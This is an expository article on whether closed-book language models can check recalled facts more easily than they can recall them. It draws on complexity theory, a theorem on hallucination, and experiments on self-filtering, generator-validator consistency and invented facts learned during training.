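# Why verifying a recalled fact may be no easier than recalling it

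## Why checking seems easier than solving, and why recalled facts may differ

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on very large amounts of text also stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If a model is asked for a fact without access to a search engine, documents or other tools, its answer has to come from these stored facts. Researchers call this condition *closed-book*, as in an exam. A closed-book model can produce an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which is called generation, or recall when the answer is a fact. It can also judge a proposed answer, called the *candidate*, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?", which is called verification, or checking.

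Checking matters because models often recall facts incorrectly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. If models checked facts more reliably than they recalled them, a model could catch such mistakes itself with one more question. The difference between the two abilities is called the *generation-verification gap*, although studies measure it in different ways. Many people expect models to be better at checking. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of training methods that rely on this expectation. In these methods, a model writes many answers, checks them itself, and learns from the ones that pass.

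### Solutions that carry their own evidence

The expectation that checking is easier than solving comes largely from puzzles. A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place. The solver must fill in the rest so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9, which means trying digits, running into contradictions and going back. Checking a filled grid means looking through the 27 rows, columns and boxes for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original clues, without needing to know how the solver filled it in. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example, in which someone receives the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers and has to find the primes. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying.

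Computer scientists study this asymmetry under the name P versus NP. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) introduces it with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed group, a program only has to look up the 44,850 pairs in it.

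P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves quickly. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If the power is three, doubling the input multiplies the time by about eight. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. If the question is whether a network contains a group of 300 mutual friends, the evidence is the list of their names. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking algorithm can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself.

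Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Fortnow believes they differ, as does the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson puts his confidence at 96%, up a point after AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A proof either way would not settle how hard these problems are in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing programs handle the cases people care about well. For example, a computer solves an ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku in a fraction of a second, and the puzzle becomes difficult only on larger grids.

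For recalled facts, the definition of NP matters more than the open question of whether P equals NP. A problem is in NP because its solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, uses this to object to the idea that checking is always easier in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He wrote that people who think a lot about P versus NP come away believing that checking is easier than solving, when they can conclude only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops. It is easy to generate a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can verify for every program whether it halts.

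The main reply in the comments was that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from ordinary experience, not from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter also thought the halting example depended on borderline cases, and gave an everyday example. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall, but someone judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments. In practice the customer just asks for a taller pile, and someone who receives a program too tangled to judge can likewise send it back. The response was that an adversary will look for the cases that fool the checker, and that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

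Asking for a clearer solution works well for sand and for programs, where many solutions exist and some are easier to check than others. It helps little with facts. France has only one capital, so a user who doubts "Paris" can't ask for another correct answer that is easier to check.

Another commenter objected that "verify" has a narrower meaning in complexity theory, where the checker receives a proof along with the answer. A recalled fact, like the halting program, comes without a proof.

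Wentworth returned to the disagreement in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He guessed that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, believes checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than "verification is easier than generation". For facts too, checking can be easier than recalling without being easy. A model might check obscure birthdays better than it recalls them and still be bad at both.

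### One memory for the answer and the check

A checker that knows the rules of sudoku can verify a filled grid from the grid alone. Checking that Paris is the capital of France is different, because neither the word "Paris" nor the question contains the evidence. A closed-book checker has to rely on its stored knowledge about France and its capital, which is the same knowledge that would have produced the answer. If that knowledge is missing or wrong, the check should fail along with the recall.

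Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, treat factual and computational gaps as different phenomena, tracing the computational kind to P versus NP and the factual kind to the difference between recalling something and recognising it. A recalled fact may be closer to some of the tasks that Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, contrasts with sudoku because checking them isn't much easier than solving them. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, often takes as much work as adding them, because the obvious check is to do the addition again. Wei also notes that preparation can create an asymmetry where there was none, since anyone with the answer key can check a competition problem. An atlas serves as an answer key for capitals, but a model checking its answer closed-book can only consult its own memory, which may contain mistakes.

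Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) state the argument most explicitly, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They observe that optimism about models correcting themselves seems to rest on the complexity argument, and reply that a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a model that works by "approximate retrieval", fetching something close to what it saw in training. They had GPT-4 solve arithmetic puzzles, colour graphs and make plans, and then criticise its own solutions. In most of these domains self-criticism made the results worse, largely because the model rejected too many of its own correct solutions, while an external program that checked correctly brought large gains. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are far stronger, so the results are mostly of historical interest. They also concern problems whose solutions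 can be checked from the problem itself. But the argument about retrieval applies more strongly to facts than to these puzzles, because stating the capital of France from memory is almost entirely retrieval, while it is debatable how much of graph colouring is.

However, the checker has something the answerer lacks, which is the candidate answer. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but its best-known city is Sydney. A model may have a strong general association between Australia and Sydney and a weaker one between Canberra and the role of capital. When asked to name the capital, it answers "Sydney". When asked whether Canberra is the capital, it starts from the word "Canberra", and what it stored about that city may now be enough for a "yes". Psychologists have long studied a similar difference in people, between remembering a name and picking it out of a list.

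A yes/no answer is also easier to produce than a name. Davidson and colleagues describe verification as a choice from a very small set of outputs, such as "True" and "False", while generation has to build a sequence from the full vocabulary, with each step adding to the difficulty. If a name takes four steps to write and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, it produces the whole name correctly about 66% of the time, whereas a checker doesn't have to write the name at all.

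Each argument fits a different kind of recall failure. If the model has stored nothing about a person's birthday, checking a proposed date is a guess. If training has left it with a false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the check will probably repeat the mistake. Seeing the proposed answer can help when the right fact is stored only weakly, or when a stronger association interferes with recalling it. Only experiments can establish how often models fail in this last way.

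### Checking by answering, and answering by checking

Comparing ideal performers supports a more definite conclusion for questions with exactly one correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine one device that always generates a correct answer and another that always verifies answers correctly, and ask whether either could perform the other's task.

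The generator can easily do the verifier's job. Given the question and the candidate "Lyon", it answers the question without using the candidate, gets "Paris", and rejects "Lyon" because the two don't match. The comparison has to allow for different wordings, so that "the city of Paris" counts as a match for "Paris", but this adds little work.

Using a checker to find an answer takes far more work than the reverse. A device that can only accept or reject answers has to try them one at a time until it accepts one. A birthday has at most 366 candidates, but a dissertation title could be any string of words that works as a title. In general, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

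So in principle, checking a fact with one right answer need never be harder than recalling it, because anyone who can recall it can check a proposed answer against their own. This doesn't show that checking is easier for an actual model. Finding the answer by checking candidates takes a long search even for a device that already verifies perfectly, but it is disputed where a model would get that ability, if not from the memory it also answers from.

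The first reduction depends on the question having a single correct answer. A model asked to name a Dutch footballer can offer any famous one, but a checker may have to judge somebody who played two matches in the second division. Comparing that candidate with the model's own answer doesn't settle the question, because a different answer may also be correct. Chandak and colleagues compare generation in such cases to throwing a dart at a board: a bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may be hard to trace. A commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that the first reduction works again if the task is to produce the complete list of correct answers, since anyone who can do that can check someone else's list against their own.

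Kalai and colleagues obtained a related result that allows for errors. They argue that generating valid text is in some sense harder than answering "Is this valid?", because a generator implicitly has to answer that question about every response it might give. Their proof turns a generator into a checker. Take a model fresh from training on raw text, which assigns a probability to every statement, and let E be the set of plausible false statements. Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and invalid otherwise. Now test this checker on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half false ones drawn at random from E. Then

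error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in checking) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, on the whole, for the statements above the threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this first stage of training. If such a checker is right 75% of the time, at least about half of what the model generates must then be wrong.

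Like the easy reduction, the inequality holds in only one direction. Poor checking implies poor generation, but a model that checks well may still generate poorly. The checker in the proof applies a cutoff to the generator's own probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover how the model would respond if asked in words whether a date was right.

### How to test checking, and what a guess is worth

The simplest test is the yes/no question. The model gets a question and one candidate answer, and must judge whether the answer is correct. If half of the candidates are correct, guessing at random or always answering "yes" scores 50%. If the mix is uneven, always giving the more common verdict scores higher. For example, if 90% of the candidates are correct, always answering "yes" scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore require a useful checker to score above the share of the larger class, and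 they subtract that share from the score. On a balanced test, this leaves even a perfect checker with 50 points instead of 100, so the subtraction shows whether a checker beats a fixed verdict but does not put checking on the same scale as recall.

Unlike a yes/no verdict, *P(True)* preserves information about how sure the model is. It is the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a given answer is correct. Song and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability of the label "Correct", and also try having the model write a justification and then a score from 1 to 10. A cutoff, say 0.5, turns P(True) back into yes/no verdicts with the same chance level as before. Another method is to measure how often a right candidate gets a higher P(True) than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The two methods can give very different scores. For example, if a model gives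 every right candidate 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts everything, so the model scores 50% on a balanced test. It scores 100% by ranking, because every right candidate gets a higher P(True) than every wrong one.

A model can also rank longer lists. If one of ten candidates is right, a random order puts it first 10% of the time. Song and colleagues also run knockout tournaments, in which the model compares its answers two at a time and the winner of each pair advances. If two of eight answers are right, choosing winners at random produces a right answer in a quarter of tournaments on average.

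Multiple choice resembles ranking, except that the model is given all the options together and one of them is guaranteed to be correct. This is *recognition*, which Chandak and colleagues show is easier than verification. Someone who can verify answers can also pick the right one by checking each option in turn, but the ability to pick isn't enough to judge a single candidate that may be wrong. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 10% with ten, but the options themselves can give the answer away. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options without the questions, it reached 41% on the ten-option exam MMLU-Pro and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA.

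One remedy is to show the options separately and give credit only if the model accepts the right one and rejects all the others. With four options, a model that accepts or rejects each at random would earn credit one time in sixteen. Chandak and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 50% in this format on hard competition mathematics, close to the 52% it scored when writing out its own answers. It scored much higher on ordinary multiple choice. Much of the apparent advantage of checking can thus come from the list of options.

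The chance levels also make raw scores treacherous. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has no idea about the other 50. On open questions, where a blind guess almost never hits, it scores 50%. Now give it the same questions in yes/no form, half with right candidates and half with wrong ones. It gets the 50 it knows, tosses a coin on the rest and wins 25 of those, for a score of 75%. Its knowledge has not changed. The other formats yield yet other figures for the same model:

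| Format | Chance level | Score of a model that knows 50 of 100 answers and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | near 0% | 50% |
| Yes/no, half of the candidates right | 50% | 75% |
| Ranking one right and one wrong candidate | 50% | 75% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 62.5% |
| Multiple choice, ten options | 10% | 55% |
| Four options shown separately, all verdicts must be right | 6.25% (coin tosses) | about 53% |

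To correct a score for guessing, we subtract the chance level and divide by the difference between 100% and chance. On yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, a score of 75% becomes 25 divided by 50, or 50%, the same as on the open questions. A second model with 50% on open questions and 85% on yes/no questions has a corrected yes/no score of 70%, so it checks better than it recalls. A third model, with 50% and 65%, has a corrected score of 30%, so it checks worse than it recalls even though its uncorrected yes/no score is higher than its open-question score.

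The correction is too simple because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that knows only that the capital of France is a city can reject "Banana", an example from Davidson and colleagues, but needs to know more to reject "London". Wrong candidates that are easy to reject therefore raise a model's score even if it knows the fact no better.

Hard wrong candidates can lower the score just as far. The model that recalls half of the answers can check a candidate by answering the question itself and comparing. It then accepts 25 of the 50 right candidates and wrongly rejects the other 25. If none of the 50 wrong candidates match its own mistakes, it rejects them all and scores 75% using only recall. But if the tester proposes the model's own wrong answer wherever it would have given one, the model accepts 25 of the wrong candidates and its score falls to 50%,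 no better than chance.

A model that recalls 80% of the answers can correctly judge 80% of its own answers by approving all of them. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much accuracy rises when the model filters its own answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model keeps 50, of which 40 are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. A filter that discards answers at random gains nothing on average. Answering again and comparing also gains nothing if the model gives the same answer each time, because it then approves all its mistakes. To gain anything, the check has to use stored knowledge that did not decide the first answer.

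## Filtering a model's own trivia answers: the Natural Questions test

If a check draws on stored knowledge that the first answer missed, a model should get better at trivia by discarding answers it rates as unlikely to be correct. Song and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, each with a list of accepted answers. They expected the filter to fail because they thought success on a trivia question depends only on whether the model's training included the fact. None of the 21 models they tried gained as much as one percentage point.

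### Accuracy before and after the filter

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because its output is partly random. Song and colleagues had every model answer each of 3,610 questions 128 times and then judge each answer once. They calculated the gap, the change in accuracy after filtering, for each question and then averaged the results.

Suppose we ask a model ten times which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The right answer is St. Louis, but Chicago had first won the Games, and Paris hosted the previous ones. The model answers "St. Louis" four times, "Chicago" four times and "Paris" twice, so its accuracy is 40%. It then gives St. Louis a 0.9 probability of being correct, Chicago 0.7 and Paris 0.3. A filter that keeps everything above 0.8 leaves only the four right answers, which raises accuracy to 100%, a gap of 60 points. With a cutoff of 0.6, the filter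 also keeps the four Chicago answers, so half of the remaining eight are right and the gap is 10 points. If the model had instead given Chicago 0.9 and St. Louis 0.7, a cutoff of 0.8 would have kept only wrong answers, for a gap of −40 points.

If all ten answers had been "Chicago", the gap would have been zero no matter how well the model checked them. A filter can help only on questions where the model gives both right and wrong answers.

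The 21 models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Song and colleagues chose base models because assistant training can confound the comparison. Llama 3.1's assistant training, for instance, already included a form of self-improvement.

The researchers scored each answer by the probability of the label "Correct" and tried two filters. One kept the top fifth of the answers to each question, and the other kept every answer that scored above 0.8.

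### Trivia, school maths and sudoku

The table shows accuracy before filtering and the gap in percentage points for four sizes of Qwen-2. The trivia and maths columns use the top-fifth filter.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Maths accuracy | Maths gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.51% | −0.06 | 26.19% | +3.39 | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | +0.04 | 48.82% | +5.27 | 0.62% | +0.04 |
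| 7 billion | 29.09% | +0.79 | 76.42% | +4.66 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | +0.28 | 81.69% | +2.38 | 8.82% | +16.99 |

Trivia accuracy grew more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the trivia gap stayed close to zero. The larger models had learned many more facts without getting noticeably better at choosing among their own answers. The fixed cutoff of 0.8 did no better, with gaps between −0.05 and +0.02. Of the 42 gaps across all 21 models and both filters, 26 were negative. The highest was the 0.79 points in the table, and the lowest was −2.31 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

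With the same wording of the check and the same filter, all four Qwen-2 models gained between two and five points on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, but almost nothing on trivia. This is evidence against the explanation that base models simply can't follow an instruction to judge an answer. The check was not dependable even on maths, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 lost 5.61 points with it.

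Checking should have a much bigger advantage in Sudoku than in trivia. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a single solution, and had the models reason in writing when both solving and checking. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.82% of them, and filtering raised this by 17 points to almost 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. In the other families, too, only the biggest models improved clearly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, went from 1.68% to about 7%.

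The failure of the smaller models surprised the researchers, who suspect that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning. Models have probably seen many examples of maths being checked during training, but few of sudokus being checked. A given model can therefore fail to check a task that is easy to check in theory.

The largest Qwen-2 had the necessary ability. It gained 17 points on sudoku, where the evidence was in the grid, and 0.28 on trivia, where the evidence had to come from memory. Part of that difference may come from the method, because the model wrote out its reasoning about sudoku but judged trivia with a single word. The comparison with school maths doesn't have this weakness, but the difference there is only a few points.

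### Why a model's own mistakes are hard for it to reject

When a model hasn't stored a fact, it can neither recall the fact nor check it, as Song and colleagues expected. The gaps are also small for a second reason, which applies even when the model has stored the fact. Its wrong answers are the ones it already rates as plausible, rather than a random selection of all possible wrong answers.

In the Olympics example, a tester who picks wrong candidates from a list of the world's cities will mostly propose places like Nairobi or Lima. A model with even a vague memory of early Olympic history can reject those, but it would never have proposed them itself. When it filters its own answers, the wrong candidates are Chicago and Paris, and the associations that produced "Chicago" also count in its favour during the check. This is a selection effect, because generating the candidates has already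 excluded the ones that are easy to reject.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that verifying a recalled fact may be no easier than recalling it. The researchers had 14 models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA without any documents. Each model answered a question several times, then saw four of its own answers and chose the best. The researchers compared the accuracy of the chosen answer with that of one picked at random from the same four. For GPT-4-turbo, choosing raised accuracy from 79.9% to 80.1%. Across all 14 models, accuracy fell by an average of one point, but this includes the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which fell from 37.1% to 20.2% and often failed to reply in the required format. Without it, the average is a gain of 0.2 points. Only two models improved by a statistically significant amount, GPT-3.5-turbo by 2.1 points and the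 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by 3.2.

Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong answers easier to rule out by replacing each one with the right answer to some other question, while keeping each model's right answers. The models were now much better at choosing answers than at generating them, although they knew no more than before.

The replacement can't help on a question where all the answers were wrong, because they all remain wrong, so the improvement must come from questions where at least one answer was right. In the original test, the right answer was often among those the models could choose from, but they picked a plausible wrong one.

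However, a borrowed answer may be of the wrong kind, such as a year in reply to a question about a person, and a model can reject it without knowing the fact. The experiment shows that a model's own mistakes are harder to reject than borrowed answers, but not that they are harder to reject than somebody else's plausible mistakes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, because their models judged other models' answers as well as their own. They tested 37 models on nine tasks, from sudoku and mathematics to science exams. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking related models' answers, and most from checking unrelated models' answers. Models accepted wrong answers more often the more closely the other model's solutions resembled their own.

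These results average over many tasks, most of which don't test recall, but they fit the selection effect well. Two models with similar associations will tend to rate the same mistakes as plausible.

In the maths tests by Song and colleagues, the gap for a given checker shrank as the answering model became more capable. They attribute this to more capable models making errors that are harder to detect, although these models also leave fewer errors for a filter to remove.

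### Random errors and likely errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model errs at least about twice as often when generating answers as when checking them. Their proof shows why a filter may not help, even though this gap suggests it should.

The checker in the proof accepts a statement if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Half of the checker's test statements come from the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from those false statements.

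Each false statement that the checker accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the checking error, because that is its share of the test. The checker accepts a statement only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted false statement adds more than twice as much to the generation error as to the checking error.

The checker can also go wrong by rejecting true statements. Suppose that the rejected ones make up a share q of the training text. Since true statements fill only half of the test, they add q/2 to the checking error. The argument then follows the model's own probability:

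1. In the training text, which by assumption contains no falsehoods, statements below the cutoff have a total share of q. The model gives these statements a total probability that differs from q by at most δ, the correction for poor calibration.
2. Very little of this probability can belong to true statements. There are |V| true statements in all, and those below the cutoff have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they get at most |V|/|E|.
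3. The rest, at least q − |V|/|E| − δ, must belong to false statements, which the model will generate at that rate.

That is twice the q/2 from the checking error, minus the two corrections. Adding the errors above and below the cutoff gives the theorem.

For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the checker rejects them all, including the true one, and its error rate is 50%. The theorem then gives a generation error of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

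Kalai and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict how often base models will get arbitrary facts wrong. A checker can only guess about a birthday that never appeared in training. To estimate how common such birthdays are, they adapt a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Song and colleagues had this case in mind, in which the model lacks the fact and can neither recall nor verify it.

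Suppose instead that the model half-remembers a birthday, giving the true date, 12 March, a probability of 40% and 21 March 60%. Both are far above 1/364, so the checker accepts them and rejects the other 363 dates. Its only mistake is accepting 21 March. Half of the test uses false dates, drawn evenly from 364, so the error rate is 1/728, or about 0.14%.

By this measure the checker is nearly perfect, but it is useless as a filter. The model generates a wrong date 60% of the time, and the checker accepts all of those answers. The gap is zero. A stricter filter that kept only the more probable date would lower accuracy, because it would always keep 21 March, the wrong date.

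The theorem also holds in this case, but it implies only that the generation error is at least zero. Its test draws false statements at random, so a mistake the model makes constantly counts no more than one it would never make. When a filter is applied to the model's own answers, each mistake comes up as often as the model makes it.

### When the answer and the verdict disagree

When a model rejects its own answer, the original answer may still be right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but responded "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

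They measure *generator-validator consistency*, the percentage of cases in which a model's answers and its verdicts agree. For trivia, they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer to each question, then asked it in a separate prompt which was correct. For example, a model asked for Bruce Willis's real first name might give "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. It is consistent if it then picks "Walter". The order of the two options is random, so guessing scores 50%. If the model were only asked whether its own answer was correct, it could score 100% by always responding "correct".

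GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of the trivia questions, GPT-3.5 on 89.6%, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, on 79.9%. GPT-4's average over five kinds of task was only 76%. We would expect high agreement on facts if answers and verdicts come from the same memory. But the test is also easier than judging a real mistake, because the model wrote the second option as a wrong answer.

Consistency doesn't directly measure truth, since a model can state a false belief and then confirm it. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy. Alpaca-30B gave an accepted answer to 66.3% of the trivia questions, and its verdicts were right 65.4% of the time. The verdicts were no more accurate than the answers, even before any correction for guessing.

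When a model rejects some of its own answers, the accuracy of the rest depends on which answers it rejects, not just how many. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the model rejects ten. If six of those ten were right, then 54 of the remaining 90 are right, and accuracy is still 60%. If only one was right, accuracy rises to about 66%, and if nine were right, it falls to about 57%.

On trivia, answers that the verdict confirmed scored about 10% higher than the others, so disagreement carried some information. Li and colleagues tried to use this by training Alpaca-30B further on the cases where its answer and verdict agreed. After three rounds, its consistency on trivia had risen from 79.9% to 96.4%, but its accuracy in answering had risen only from 66.3% to 67.5%. Training on all of its answers, without the filter, gave 68.4%, so the filter had not helped the model recall more facts. The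 verdicts became somewhat more accurate, rising to 69.6%, perhaps because they had moved closer to the answers.

### How far the result reaches

Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. In their tests, the trivia gap was no wider for more capable models, and GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in the TriviaQA experiment, gained only 0.2 points. But none of these models had been trained to reason at length before answering, as models now are.

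The study by Lu and colleagues includes models that do, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and has every model reason in writing before both the answer and the verdict. These models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The study also found that checking helps less on knowledge tasks than on mathematics and logic, which Lu and colleagues say confirms and extends the earlier trivia result. It isn't an exact repeat, because its knowledge tasks come from MMLU, GPQA and CommonsenseQA, which are normally multiple-choice tests and so involve recognising an answer more than recalling one.

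Reasoning models may also show a small gap because they already check their work while answering, which leaves little for a second check to find, even if the model checks well. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but it suggests that the newer models do check as they answer. Such checking can't explain the near-zero gaps of the older base models, which gained from the same kind of second check on school maths.

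Having only one verdict per trivia answer matters less. The researchers read the score directly from the model as the probability of the word "Correct", so repeating the prompt would have given the same score. For checks whose verdicts can vary, Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each of a set of maths answers. The larger models nearly always gave the same verdict on a given answer.

A different kind of check might have done better. On trivia, Song and colleagues report only the one-word judgement, although on maths they also tried written justifications and knockout tournaments. They used cutoffs that had worked well across models, and they warn that the best cutoff for one task may not suit another. Jiang and colleagues did try written reasoning on trivia, adding worked explanations to the examples in the prompt for three LLaMA-2 chat models, but the models' choices were still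 slightly worse than random picks.

The gap compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't measure whether a model can notice that it doesn't know somebody's birthday at all. Noticing this would help a user, who could then look the date up. The measure used by Lu and colleagues includes this benefit. They pool all the answers in a dataset that the model accepts, and subtract the model's original accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right. A model that rejected everything it said about unfamiliar people would score well. Even so, they found little gain from self-checking on any task.

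Jiang and colleagues found exceptions to the null result in two models that had learned by filling in missing stretches of text, whereas most language models learn by predicting what comes next. When the two models chose among their own trivia answers, Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 34.5% and Flan-UL2's rose from 52.7% to 56.9%, so both can evidently choose noticeably better than chance. The type of training may be the reason, but the researchers are cautious because the models' training data also differed.

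In all of these tests, researchers ask a model in words to judge its own answers. Other researchers have instead used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to choose among 1,000 sampled answers. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues did find a factual gap when they supplied the candidate answers themselves, but they left the filtering of a model's own answers for separate study.

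## Invented facts traced through training: when checking comes before recall

When Song and colleagues filtered models' own trivia answers, they had no record of how often each fact had appeared in the training text. Davidson and colleagues controlled this by inventing facts, teaching them to models, and testing both recall and checking throughout training. The models could check a fact before they could recall it. This is the strongest evidence against the null result on trivia.

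### A cure for a disease that doesn't exist

One of the invented facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Davidson and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 150 such facts about medicine, politics, religion, science, society and societal bias. Each fact came with ten differently worded sentences, each containing both halves of the fact.

The researchers trained eight models on these 1,500 sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and had already been trained as assistants, so they could follow test instructions. The researchers tested them after every epoch, which is one pass through all the sentences. After five epochs, for example, a model has been trained on each fact 50 times.

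To test recall, the researchers asked the model "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" To test checking, they showed it the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and had it reason briefly before responding "True" or "False". They asked once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model that always responded "True" would be right only half the time.

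A model might also learn to bring up Hoibalbali whenever a question mentions a disease. To rule this out, the researchers asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and what disease penicillin cures. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its starting level, so the model had not applied the new facts to real diseases and drugs.

The controls use real diseases because whether an invented drug also cures another invented disease has no definite answer. But a model can reject malaria because of what it knows about malaria. A model that accepted every pairing of two invented names would pass all of these checks without having learned which drug belongs to which disease. The recall question requires the exact name, so some of checking's lead in this experiment may come from that difference.

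### Learned first and forgotten last

In all eight models, accuracy in checking rose earlier than accuracy in recall, and the order was the same in nearly every category of fact. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on how much a model has seen of a fact:

1. After too little exposure, the model can neither recall the fact nor check it.
2. After more, it recognises the right answer as correct but often can't produce it. This is where the gap appears.
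3. After enough exposure, recall catches up and the two abilities converge.

The gap is therefore a stage in learning a particular fact. A test that included only facts from the first and third regimes would show no gap, even if every fact in the third regime had once been in the second.

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, to see what they would retain. Recall of the invented facts fell along with the models' ability to predict the original sentences. Checking declined less and then levelled off, even after recall had collapsed.

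In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on new sentences that gave a different answer to the same question. When asked the open question, the models switched to the new answer. When asked to check an answer, they accepted the new one and often still accepted the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. Such a model may therefore confirm an outdated answer even though it gives the current one when asked an open question.

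A distinction from older work on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), which Davidson and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research, helps explain this. Finding the missing half of a fact is a relative task, in which the right answer only has to score higher than the others, while judging a complete fact is an absolute task, in which the score has to pass a threshold.

Suppose a model links each drug to the disease with a strength between 0 and 1, answers with the strongest candidate, and accepts any proposed candidate above 0.5. Early in training, Hoibalbali has a strength of 0.6, but penicillin, which appears in many sentences about cures, has 0.7. The model answers "penicillin", yet it accepts Hoibalbali when someone proposes it. Further training raises Hoibalbali to 0.8, and the model recalls it too. If unrelated training lowers it to 0.6 again, the model no longer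 recalls it but still accepts it. If an update instead adds a new cure at 0.9 and leaves Hoibalbali at 0.8, the model answers with the new cure and accepts both. The numbers are made up, and the experiments don't show that models work this way, but this one mechanism could produce all three results.

The unfamiliar names may make recall harder, since a model has to write "Hoibalbali" in several steps. The gap between checking and recall might be smaller for an answer such as "Paris".

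The form of the training also matters. The models saw the facts only as statements, never as answers to questions, and a statement containing both names is more like the check than the open question. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compares training a model first on statements and then on questions and answers with training it on a mixture of both. Mixed training gave more than 38 points higher accuracy on questions about facts the model had seen only as statements. Recall may lag partly because statements alone are a poor way to teach it. Davidson and colleagues did try presenting each sentence as the reply to a question about how the two names were related, but this didn't work well.

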